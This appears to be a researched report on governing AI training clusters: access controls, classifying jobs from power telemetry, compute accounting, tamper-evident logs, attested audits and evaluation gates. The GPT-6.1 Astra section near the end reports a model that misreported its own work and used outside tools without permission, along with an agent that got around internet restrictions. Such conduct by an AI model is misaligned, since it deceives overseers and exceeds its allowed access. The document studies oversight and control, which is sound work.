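Guo and colleagues advise designers to include security from the start, because tools that come with the cluster's own software tend to slow it less than tools an operator adds later. They offer this as professional advice and don't compare two clusters, so it only modestly supports the argument that controls added late slow a cluster more.

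Operators can add some controls to existing systems. According to the University of Cambridge's *MultiFactor Authentication (MFA)*, the university made a second login step compulsory on its existing supercomputer service, CSD3, on 1 November 2022. Users now enter a six-digit code that changes every 30 seconds, as well as using their password or key. Such a change affects every user but does not require the operator to replace the chips, cables or storage.

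Physical choices are harder to reverse. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues had about 550 square metres and 5 megawatts for Isambard-AI, and the suppliers fitted as many GPUs as the power limit allowed. Later equipment that used much electricity would probably have to replace some of those GPUs or wait for a larger power supply. The team also bought two storage systems, one of 20 pebibytes and a smaller one of 3.5 pebibytes that adds flexibility for secure access and sharing. They had asked for storage that could keep different tenants' sensitive industrial and medical data separate, which a project could not easily have added through its own software.

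RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights offers a way to decide how much security to plan for. Nevo and colleagues define five levels by the attacker that each should be able to stop:

- **Level 1:** amateurs.
- **Level 2:** professional hackers looking for easy opportunities.
- **Level 3:** criminal groups and insiders.
- **Level 4:** standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations.
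- **Level 5:** the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

Much of the work to reach the middle levels concerns accounts, staff and software. An operator can keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people read them, and harden the programs through which people use a model. It can make most of these changes on a running cluster, though some existing jobs may break.

Level 5 depends much more on the building and the hardware. Nevo and colleagues recommend completely isolated networks for training and research, physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and hardware that lets people use a model without giving them its weights. They think AI companies would need help from national security agencies to reach this level.

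The limit on outgoing data makes a model's weights slow to steal. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 140 gigabytes. Copying it over a link that carries 10 kilobytes a second would take a thief more than five months. Text answers are far smaller, so a modest number of people could still use the model over the same link.

No ordinary user of Isambard-AI could work under that limit, because researchers have to copy their results off the machine before their projects end. The operator of a public research cluster therefore could not upgrade it to level 5 later, and would need a separate installation, or at least a separately wired part of the site, for any model that required that level. Isambard-AI was not designed for secrets of that kind, and Alam and colleagues write that only "Official", the lowest of the British government's three security classifications,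 applies to it.

### The intrusions of May 2020

In May 2020, intruders broke into academic supercomputers in several European countries. Edinburgh's ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, closed to users on 11 May for more than a week. German centres took several machines offline the same week. CSCS, which now runs Alps, cut off outside access to its systems soon afterwards.

The security team of EGI, a federation of research computing centres, reported that the intruders had moved between sites with stolen SSH credentials and mined cryptocurrency on compromised machines. The main weakness was therefore how people logged in. Researchers often have accounts at several centres, so one theft can expose more than one machine, and a stolen key without an expiry date may keep working long after the theft. When ARCHER reopened, its users had to replace their keys and passwords and log in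 with both a key and a password.

Isambard's 12-hour certificates would have given the intruders much less time to use what they had stolen, although an intruder who acted within hours could still have got in. The closures also affected researchers whose accounts were safe. When an operator does not know which accounts an intruder controls, shutting everyone out may be its only safe choice. Separate accounts for each project and a switch that can cut off one user let the operator shut out fewer people, provided it can identify the right user from the logs.

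The episode is weaker evidence about the theft of AI models. Cryptocurrency mining uses a lot of computing power and is fairly easy to notice, but a thief who wanted one valuable file would have had good reason to avoid detection.

### How designs compare with use

When Alam and colleagues described the access system, it served the first phase of Isambard-AI, which had 168 GPUs. The full machine has more than 30 times as many. In the largest trial they report, 45 people at a training workshop logged in and ran notebooks at once. The University of Bristol has since counted thousands of users across the national programme. In 2024, an independent assessment against the British government's cybersecurity framework was still to come. Alam and colleagues do not say how quickly staff could cut off a user, or whether they had rehearsed doing so.

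The other designs are further from use. Guo and colleagues call their 2024 layout a conceptual guide, not a checklist, and *AI Sandbox* describes controls that its planners intend to build. To judge any of them, an outsider would need operating records showing how many accounts stayed open after their owners left, how many exceptions administrators granted, and how long it took to cancel a job after an alert.

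Good results on all of these would show only that access is well controlled. The doctoral student in the example has a genuine identity, a valid certificate and an account properly separated from everyone else's. If she used them to train a harmful model, nothing in Isambard's access design would test the model.

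## Experiments on what logs reveal and what can be proved about a job

The operator knows who the doctoral student is from her login, but not what she is running. It could find out by reading her code and data, but Heim and colleagues call that unacceptable on a commercial cloud, where providers look at customers' data without permission only when the law requires it or when they need to keep the cluster working. Researchers have tried two other methods. In the first, the operator infers the type and size of a job from readings such as power draw. In the second, the tenant proves a specific statement about the job, for example that a model got a certain score on a test, without handing over the model.

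### How an operator classifies jobs

Workload classification means inferring from telemetry what kind of job is running. Telemetry can cover the whole cluster, such as power draw and traffic between nodes, or individual chips, such as their utilization, memory use and temperature. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers in 2023 and 2024 and found that providers often already collect both kinds to improve their services.

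Training and inference (using a finished model to answer requests) look different from outside because training involves extra steps. Both pass data forward through the model, but training also makes a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) therefore estimate that training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as inference on it.

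When thousands of chips train one model, they pause at the same moments to exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud servers in which these shared peaks were large enough to affect electricity planning. A data centre could allocate only about 3 per cent more power than its nominal limit if the servers were training, compared with about 21 per cent for inference.

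To build a classifier, an operator first runs known jobs on each type of hardware it offers and labels the recordings. A program divides the recordings into windows of perhaps 30 seconds and summarises each with numbers such as the average power, how much the power varies and whether it follows a regular rhythm. A learning algorithm then looks for combinations of these numbers that distinguish the labels. A common choice is a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees. The operator then tests the classifier on recordings that were not used to train it.

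The output is a label, such as "training", and usually a probability. The operator decides how high the probability must be to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more training runs but also flags more jobs that aren't training.

Heim and colleagues want providers to compare this label with what the customer has declared, and to follow up if the classifier is unsure. The simplest classification uses the number of connected chips a customer rents and needs no learning algorithm, because a customer who rents tens of thousands is much more likely than others to be training a large model.

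### Experiments from 2022 to 2026

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released recordings of 3,430 labelled jobs from a research cluster. They invited others to use one minute of readings from seven GPU sensors to identify which of 26 types of neural network a job was running. The researchers' own best model, a random forest, correctly classified 93.02 per cent of samples from the middle of a job. The best result on samples from the first minute was 83.17 per cent, possibly because different jobs load their data in much the same way.

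All the jobs in the challenge were AI training, so it did not test whether a classifier could tell training from other work. Its organisers wanted to help operators schedule jobs and waste less computing time. An error rate of 7 per cent does little harm for those purposes, but it does more if each error leads to a report to a regulator. A later classifier had an error rate of 5 per cent on the same data, and Heim and colleagues thought even that might be too high for reporting to a regulator.

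Rahman and Tajdari tested the distinction that matters more for oversight, whether a chip is training a model or doing something else. They took readings every second from nine built-in counters that cover power, temperature, memory, clock speeds and data traffic. Taking these readings does not measurably slow the job, whereas they report that an earlier method using a detailed profiling tool added at least 1,200 per cent to the running time. Their dataset covers 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU hours, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference runs and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and video processing.

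A random forest classified 98.2 per cent of the 30-second windows correctly. It recognised 98.9 per cent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. Rahman and Tajdari then tested the classifier on each GPU model after leaving that model out of the examples it learned from, and accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. Classifiers that learned from only one GPU model did worse, and often scored below 50 per cent when they learned from a consumer card and were tested on a data centre chip. An operator that buys a new generation of chips could therefore start with its old classifier, provided that classifier learned from a good variety of hardware.

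Built-in counters are harder to trust when the operator is under suspicion, because the operator controls the software that reads them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 ordinary five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, and it was right 97 per cent of the time on models that were absent from its examples. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power draw when the software updated the weights and the chip spent much of its time moving data in and out of memory.

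Installing a probe on every chip would be a large job, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a regulator could detect training with a single power meter for a whole facility. They looked for the rhythm of training, a cycle of calculation and communication that repeats about once a second. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so they borrowed a method from sonar that tracks a drifting signal. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98 per cent with no drift but only 23 per cent with moderate drift.

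The meter would need only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. However, Kimpson and colleagues generated all their data with a simulation. In it, one job had 90 per cent of the facility's peak power, and the method had to classify that job as training or inference. A university cluster with hundreds of medium-sized jobs may have no dominant rhythm. Other machinery with a similar cycle could also cause a false alarm.

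| Experiment | Main result | Unfamiliar models or chips in the test? | Disguised jobs in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 93.02% of network types correct | No | No |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% correct on training or not | Yes, new jobs and new chips | Yes |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% correct on three kinds of work | Yes, new models, but on one chip | Yes |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of undisguised training found | Simulated data only | Yes |

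In the three experiments that included deliberately disguised jobs, some disguises lowered detection considerably, usually at a cost in training speed or efficiency.

In all four experiments, the researchers chose or simulated the jobs themselves, so the jobs were probably more uniform than those of real tenants. Gargiulo and Kulp ran each job in a continuous loop and made sure every training recording contained at least one complete update of the weights, whereas a random five-second sample from a large training run might not contain one.

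The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may look more alike as their designs converge, and that models increasingly gain ability from extra computing during inference. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, since the model spends much of the run producing attempts for the training software to score. Gargiulo and Kulp did not include reinforcement learning among their three types of training, although OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for it and other activities.

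Training is also a normal use of Isambard-AI and of any company's research cluster, so correctly detecting it there is not evidence of misuse. Classification is more useful when a tenant has permission only for something narrower, such as inference, or when the readings do not match what the tenant has declared. To learn what an AI system is trying to do inside a job, an operator needs to monitor the system's activity.

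### Compute accounting

Some rules apply only above a certain amount of computing, so the operator may also need to know how large a training run is. Compute accounting estimates the number of arithmetic operations a job has used, by the same multiplication that gives a provider its customer's maximum:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Suppose a tenant trains a model on 10,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the peak speed of an H100 at a precision common in AI training, and the operator assumes that the job achieves 40 per cent of that. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, so the result is:

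10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This run would be just over the line. But the operator knows the number of chips and the hours from its billing records, while the 40 per cent is an assumption, and a small error in it changes the answer:

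| Share of peak achieved | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 35% | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 40% | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 45% | 1.15 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The estimate falls below the threshold at 39 per cent. A one-day outage would have the same effect, because 29 days at 40 per cent come to 9.9 × 10²⁴.

Heim and colleagues distinguish this theoretical estimate from an empirical one, which the operator makes by measuring what the chips did. Chips have counters that record how many instructions they execute. The operator can also use memory traffic, traffic between nodes, or power draw, although power does not rise in proportion to the work done. Even a perfect count gives only an upper limit on the computing used for training on that cluster, since some operations may have been unrelated to training. The count would also miss any training done on another operator's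 cluster, which the EU threshold includes.

The theoretical estimate is better at ruling tenants out. Reaching 10²⁵ operations in 30 days would take about 3,900 of these chips even at full speed, so the operator could ignore a tenant that rented fewer for that period and had no earlier training to add to the total. For tenants near the threshold, the operator could report a range and ask the developer for its own count.

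Such estimates are easy to get wrong. Heim and colleagues' figure of 60,000 H100 chips for the former American threshold of 10²⁶ operations is too high at the peak speed used here. Over the same 90 days and at the same 34 per cent of peak, that many chips would perform about 1.57 × 10²⁶ operations, so about 38,000 would be enough. Isambard-AI could therefore reach the threshold in about 21 months of uninterrupted work, rather than the roughly 33 months that the figure of 60,000 implies.

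A public machine is closer to reaching the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The largest Apertus run used six million GPU hours, which amounts to about 7.3 × 10²⁴ operations at 34 per cent of the H100's peak speed. The run would have crossed the threshold at about 47 per cent of peak speed.

### The false-alarm problem

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if the jobs it is meant to detect are rare. For example, a hypothetical cluster runs 1,000,000 jobs a year, of which 100 are of concern. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 99 per cent, meaning that it flags 99 out of every 100 jobs of concern, and a specificity of 99 per cent, meaning that it wrongly flags 1 out of every 100 other jobs.

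| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs of concern | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other jobs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The operator gets 10,098 alarms, and only about 1 in 100 is real. If staff spent half an hour on each, they would need about 5,000 hours, roughly a year's work for three people. They might also get used to dismissing alarms. Automatically cancelling every flagged job would save that time but stop almost 10,000 legitimate jobs.

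Making the classifier more sensitive would barely help, because it already misses only one job. Specificity matters far more. At 99.99 per cent specificity, the operator would get about 100 false alarms, so about half of all alarms would be real. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of non-training windows. At that rate, the invented cluster would have more than 30,000 false alarms. Their high overall accuracy comes from a collection in which 62 per cent of the runs were training, so an operator cannot use that accuracy figure to judge a search for something rare.

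An operator can reduce false alarms by narrowing the search before classifying jobs. If all 100 jobs of concern were among the 2,000 largest, and the operator classified only those 2,000, it would correctly flag 99 jobs and wrongly flag 19. This is the advantage of Heim and colleagues' plan to look only at customers with enough hardware for a very large training run. But the same filter would miss a small job that was dangerous because of its subject, such as training a model on biological data.

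Repeated checks create more false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues' method works on five-minute samples, or 288 a day. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per sample, a facility that did no large-scale training would set off about three alarms a day. They therefore also judged a whole day's readings together, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

With error rates like these, an alarm is a reason to ask the tenant what the job is or to check other records, but it is weak grounds for closing an account.

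### Logs that resist tampering

An investigator needs to know that nobody has altered the records before relying on them in a dispute. An intruder may want to delete the traces of a break-in. A research team may want to change the record of a failed test, and the operator may too if the failure would delay its own company's model.

A write-once log accepts new entries but does not let anyone, including administrators, change or delete old ones before a set date. To create one, the operator can use storage that blocks changes and deletions, or immediately copy each entry to a machine that somebody else controls. Isambard already has part of the second arrangement, because the university's IT department runs the programs that forward its login records.

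Another technique makes changes visible. The logging software computes a hash of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the entry changes. It includes the previous fingerprint in each calculation, so that the entries form a chain:

fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n + fingerprint of entry n − 1)

Suppose entry 41 records that a checkpoint failed a safety test and entry 42 records that training resumed. If somebody later changes "failed" to "passed", entry 41's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one stored with entry 42. Someone who controls the whole log could hide the change by recalculating the fingerprints from that point on. To guard against this, the operator regularly gives the latest fingerprint to an outsider, who can later compare it with the log. The outsider does not need to see the entries, so the tenants' work stays private.

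Both techniques preserve whatever somebody put into the log, including a report of a test that never took place. The readings therefore need protection from the moment the chip produces them. Rahman and Tajdari set out three requirements for monitoring an operator that might cheat. The monitoring software must read the counters by a route that the operator cannot alter. The hardware must sign the readings, with a safeguard against replaying old ones. The machine must also prove that it started the genuine monitoring software. An operator monitoring its tenants has an easier problem, because ordinary cloud customers control their own programs but not the system underneath.

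### Confidential computing and attestation

Rahman and Tajdari's last requirement is an example of attestation, which usually comes with confidential computing. The processor encrypts the memory of the protected area in which the software runs, so administrators of the machine can't read or change what happens inside. An outsider can check the area before entrusting anything to it, and the basic procedure has five steps:

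1. The processor starts the protected area from a known software package and computes a hash of the package and of the machine's firmware.
2. The software inside creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the public key with a secret key that nobody can extract from the hardware.
4. The outsider checks the signature with the hardware maker's public key, then compares the hashes with those of the software they expected.
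5. If everything matches, the outsider uses the area's public key to encrypt their data, which only the software inside can decrypt.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure to prove that a stated safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions) ran on a stated model. It is designed for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other. The developer wants to keep the model's weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the questions secret so that the developer cannot train the model on them. Each checks the protected area before sending encrypted files to it.

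The software inside runs the auditor's test on the developer's model and produces one overall result, without either side seeing the other's files. The processor signs a statement that contains the result and the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The software publishes this statement in a transparency log, a public record where anyone can look it up.

In the last stage, the developer runs the audited model in another protected area and offers it to users. The software there loads a model only if its hash matches the published one, so the developer could not change even a single weight after the audit and present the new version as the audited one. Users also receive a signed statement with each answer, linking the answer to the model and its audit result.

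A similar statement could support evaluation gates on a shared cluster, because the scheduler could automatically check the signature, the checkpoint's hash and the score. The operator could then apply the same condition to every project without inspecting anyone's model.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS with Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta. They ran 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. Their protected area used ordinary processors rather than a GPU and had little memory, so they had to compress the model. For comparison, they ran the compressed model without protection and the uncompressed model on a GPU. Speeds and prices are for tokens, which are words or parts of words.

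| | Protected area | Same number of processor cores, no protection | GPU, no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Protection slowed the model by only about 10 per cent, but it more than doubled the price because the prototype needed a larger rented machine. Most of the remaining gap comes from working without a GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for the unprotected processors. By the prices in the table, the protected version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

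A test that produced 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the protected area and 8 minutes on the GPU. If a training run on 4,096 GPUs, the most that Apertus used, paused for those 15 hours, it would waste more than 60,000 GPU hours. An operator would avoid this by giving the GPUs other work or by letting training continue until the result arrived.

Chips such as the H100 also support confidential computing. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a finished system on such GPUs could have an overhead as low as five times, but they did not build or measure one. They wrote in 2025 that the protection did not extend across several GPUs, so a model too large for one chip would still need compressing. An operator would have to measure the overhead on its own chips before requiring such proofs from every project.

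Compression also affects what the proof establishes about the full-sized model. The prototype's scheme can show that a compressed model came from a particular full-sized one, and Schnabl and colleagues regard an audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation for the full-sized one. However, their two versions differed by 7.5 percentage points on the knowledge test. A developer that released the full-sized model would be relying on the compressed model's score, and a difference of that size could decide the result of a safety test with a pass mark.

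Proofs about the training itself are further from being usable. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had done less work on proving which data went into a model or how much computing its training took. One method for checking the data required the developer to share sensitive material with the checker.

### What such a proof leaves open

Everyone who relies on the statement has to trust the company that made the hardware. In the prototype this was AWS, which also ran the cloud. That would be acceptable if the suspect were a customer, but much less so if it were AWS itself. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose which statement to believe. This would weaken secrecy, because a flaw in any one of the systems could expose the model and the questions. Each statement identifies the software version that ran, so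 people can at least stop accepting statements from a version once they know it is flawed.

The proof also covers only the models that a tenant submits, so a project could have an excellent signed result for one checkpoint and never test another. The operator can prevent this only with a platform rule, such as requiring a matching statement before a tenant can continue training from a checkpoint or export a model.

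A valid signature also does not mean that the benchmark was a good one. In the toxicity benchmark that Schnabl and colleagues used, only 1.78 per cent of the prompts were attempts to get round a model's safety training, so a run of 500 prompts would include about nine. A developer could prove that its model had passed, and the auditor would still know very little about how the model responds to such attempts.

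## Tests of evaluation gates during training

A signed result can show an operator which test a project ran on which checkpoint. An evaluation gate also needs rules about when to test, how good a result must be and who may overrule it.

### The parts of a gate

A gate has five parts. The trigger is the event that closes it. The tests produce evidence, and the threshold defines what evidence is good enough. A decision-maker opens the gate or keeps it shut, and the default settles what happens if nobody has a usable result in time. For a university team training a language model on a machine like Isambard-AI, an operator could write a rule like this invented one:

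| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The project has used half its GPU hours |
| Tests | 300 attempts to get dangerous biological advice from the latest checkpoint |
| Threshold | No harmful answer |
| Decision-maker | A panel with no members from the project |
| Default | The scheduler refuses the next training job until the panel records a decision |

The gate's default determines whether training continues or stops when the testing software crashes or the panel can't agree. If training continues, a team in a hurry can gain time by leaving the tests unfinished. Stopping gives the team a reason to finish them, but a fault in the testing software could leave thousands of chips idle.

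Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts, stopping is the default, but staff have to carry it out. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a stronger version that OpenAI recommended in September 2026, in which the alert calls a staff member and automatically pauses the run. By November, OpenAI had a system called Control Room that could stop a research job's model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI built this control into the shared software that runs its models.

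### When to test

Before a training run starts, there is no finished model to test, so the developer has to rely on tests of smaller ones. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and evaluated smaller models to study their behaviour and check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Stopping a run at this stage wastes the least computing time, because the chips can do other work. However, tests on smaller models can only predict how the larger model will behave.

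A developer can also test a model whenever its training compute reaches a set amount. OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, called for tests of dangerous abilities at least every time "effective" training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as if they were extra computing. For each test, OpenAI would first train a copy of the model to be good at the dangerous task, then measure it with and without safeguards.

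If a run has a gate at every doubling of training compute and the last gate falls at the end, half of the computing takes place after the previous test. In a 90-day run at a steady speed, about as long as the largest Apertus run, that previous test would be on day 45. With a gate at every threefold increase, it would be on day 30, and the model would train for 60 days without a test.

*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues for the shorter interval between tests. It cites research in which models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing, and infers that a model's risks could change within a threefold increase. The research covers only one ability, which is not dangerous in itself, so it supports frequent testing but doesn't establish how frequent the tests should be.

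Rules based on the amount of computing used also fit newer methods poorly. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI observes that advances in reasoning can produce new abilities with less training than before. An operator could respond by testing at fixed dates, or whenever a project switches to a new method such as reinforcement learning. If training continues during the tests, however, the results will describe an outdated checkpoint.

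Access to tools and networks is another reason to test, because it changes what the same weights can do. A checkpoint that can only write text cannot reach another company's systems, but it might if a researcher lets it run code on a machine with a route to the internet. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research-cluster workloads in which its most capable models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and assessed each workload before letting it resume. Cluster operators can enforce this gate more easily than most other gates, since they control the network and can see what access a job requests.

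The next stage is internal use, when employees may give a model access to company code and messages long before any customer can use it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for Californian and European rules, covers externally released models, but it covers internal use only where a model might get around oversight.

The most familiar evaluation gate is the one before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that three company policies placed tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. A gate at release is too late to deal with theft or a model that acts outside its limits during training, because both can happen as soon as a capable checkpoint exists.

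### What published rules require

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* for SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks. They want developers to do most of the risk management work before the final training run. By then, a developer should have described how its model could cause harm, decided how much risk is acceptable, chosen the thresholds and predicted which safeguards it will need. During training and before release, the developer would only have to measure the model and let testers search for unforeseen risks.

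Their thresholds come in pairs. A key risk indicator measures something about the model, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks, and a key control indicator measures a safeguard, such as how often containment works. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own.

An invented example shows how the acceptable level of risk connects the two. Suppose a developer accepts a 1 per cent chance per year that its model breaks into an outside system. At a certain score on the hacking tasks, experts put the chance at 20 per cent without containment. If containment fails in a fraction f of cases, the developer needs:

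20% × f ≤ 1%, so f ≤ 5%

Containment must therefore work at least 95 per cent of the time. If a later checkpoint scores higher and the experts raise their estimate to 40 per cent, containment must work 97.5 per cent of the time. A developer that cannot achieve this must pause development until it can.

The arithmetic is simple, but the 20 per cent is hard to estimate. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts, who might be asked which tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of success by ten percentage points. The weakest part of the gate would then depend on expert judgement, but that judgement would be visible. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, found too little of this openness in company policies. Looking mainly at the first version of Anthropic's policy, she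 criticised the lack of rigorous justification for its numerical thresholds and called for ways to hold developers to account when they wrongly classify a dangerous model as safe.

OpenAI's framework defines in words a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. In cybersecurity, it reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. One sign of Critical self-improvement is progress sustained at five times the 2024 pace for several months.

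At the High capability level, OpenAI requires safeguards before release and suitable security during development. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development even if it never intends to release the model, and it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

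The 2023 version had four risk levels and based decisions on a model's risk score after safeguards were applied. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), OpenAI could release a model rated "medium" or below and continue developing one rated "high" or below. In both versions, OpenAI writes the standard for continuing development, though it has an interest in continuing.

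Halting training at a threshold also leaves open what to do while the evidence that a model has reached it is preliminary. In August 2026, OpenAI had early signs that its Astra model might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It decided separately for each environment whether to pause work. Some Astra training and evaluation already met the company's stricter security standards, while many other workloads stayed paused until engineers had upgraded their environments.

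Anthropic has weakened its commitment to pause development. The current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The same test result could therefore stop training in one year but not in another, depending on Anthropic's lead over its competitors.

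OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that continuing is acceptably safe.

The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff make decisions, and the investigation of incidents. Developers should review training data automatically and by hand, examine earlier runs, test alignment (whether a model does what people intend), test the model under worst-case conditions, and keep write-once records of its actions. Before approving a run, staff should write down their objections and imagine how it might go wrong. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator thezvi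 lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as the people who would approve a run.

He would add the board and ordinary technical staff, so that one layer of management does not hold every veto. He also wants OpenAI to count a model's attempt to break its limits as an incident, even if a safeguard blocks it. This matters for a gate because a blocked attempt shows that the model tried, as well as that containment worked once, and a developer that recorded only successful breaches would lose the evidence that it tried.

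The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it is less sure how the model will behave. The model's own alignment matters more once it has wider access. Frontier models train without live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out to check that the barriers still hold against current abilities.

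| Rule | What triggers a decision | Who decides or oversees | Default if the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues, 2025 | A risk indicator reaches its threshold | A named risk owner, with oversight by the board and an independent audit team | Development goes on hold |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | A model reaches High or Critical | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | At Critical, development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
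| OpenAI's training guidelines, September 2026 | A frontier reinforcement learning run is due to continue | Research lead, head of safety and chief scientist | The run should not continue without documentation |
| OpenAI's stage reviews, November 2026 | A model is due to move to the next stage | The Safety Advisory Group may review; a board committee may oversee | The model stays at its present stage |

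OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" be involved in its stage reviews, so an outsider cannot tell from the rule alone which reviews involve them. None of these rules gives a role to the cluster operator as such, although the operator would have to carry out most of the stops.

### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to a model it had released less than a month earlier. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a *Wall Street Journal* interview that thezvi quotes. The new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done. It was also more likely to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

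OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models the week before, after an agent (an AI system that acts through tools) got around its internet restrictions. The company told the *Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of those models. Internal tests had stopped a release, but OpenAI planned to reuse the same base model for further reinforcement learning and build later versions from it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A model that misreports its own work is a poor product as well as a safety problem, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to stop the release. The case is good evidence that internal tests can influence a release, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was profitable, popular and unsafe. An outsider would need the scores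 and a pass mark set beforehand to know whether a fixed rule or a discussion among managers stopped the release.

GPT-6.1 Astra also got worse while its developer was trying to improve it. An operator that had approved the new model without testing it, because GPT-6 Astra had passed, would have missed both problems.

### What a clean result proves

In the invented gate for the university cluster, the model has to get through 300 attempts without one harmful answer. Suppose it does. If each attempt is independent and the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is:

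(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A model that gives a harmful answer once in every hundred attempts has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance of passing all 300 trials, which is about 0.049, or one in twenty. At 95 per cent confidence, 300 clean trials rule out a failure rate above about 1 per cent, but not a rate just below it. The highest failure rate not ruled out at this confidence level is approximately three divided by the number of clean trials.

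| Independent trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

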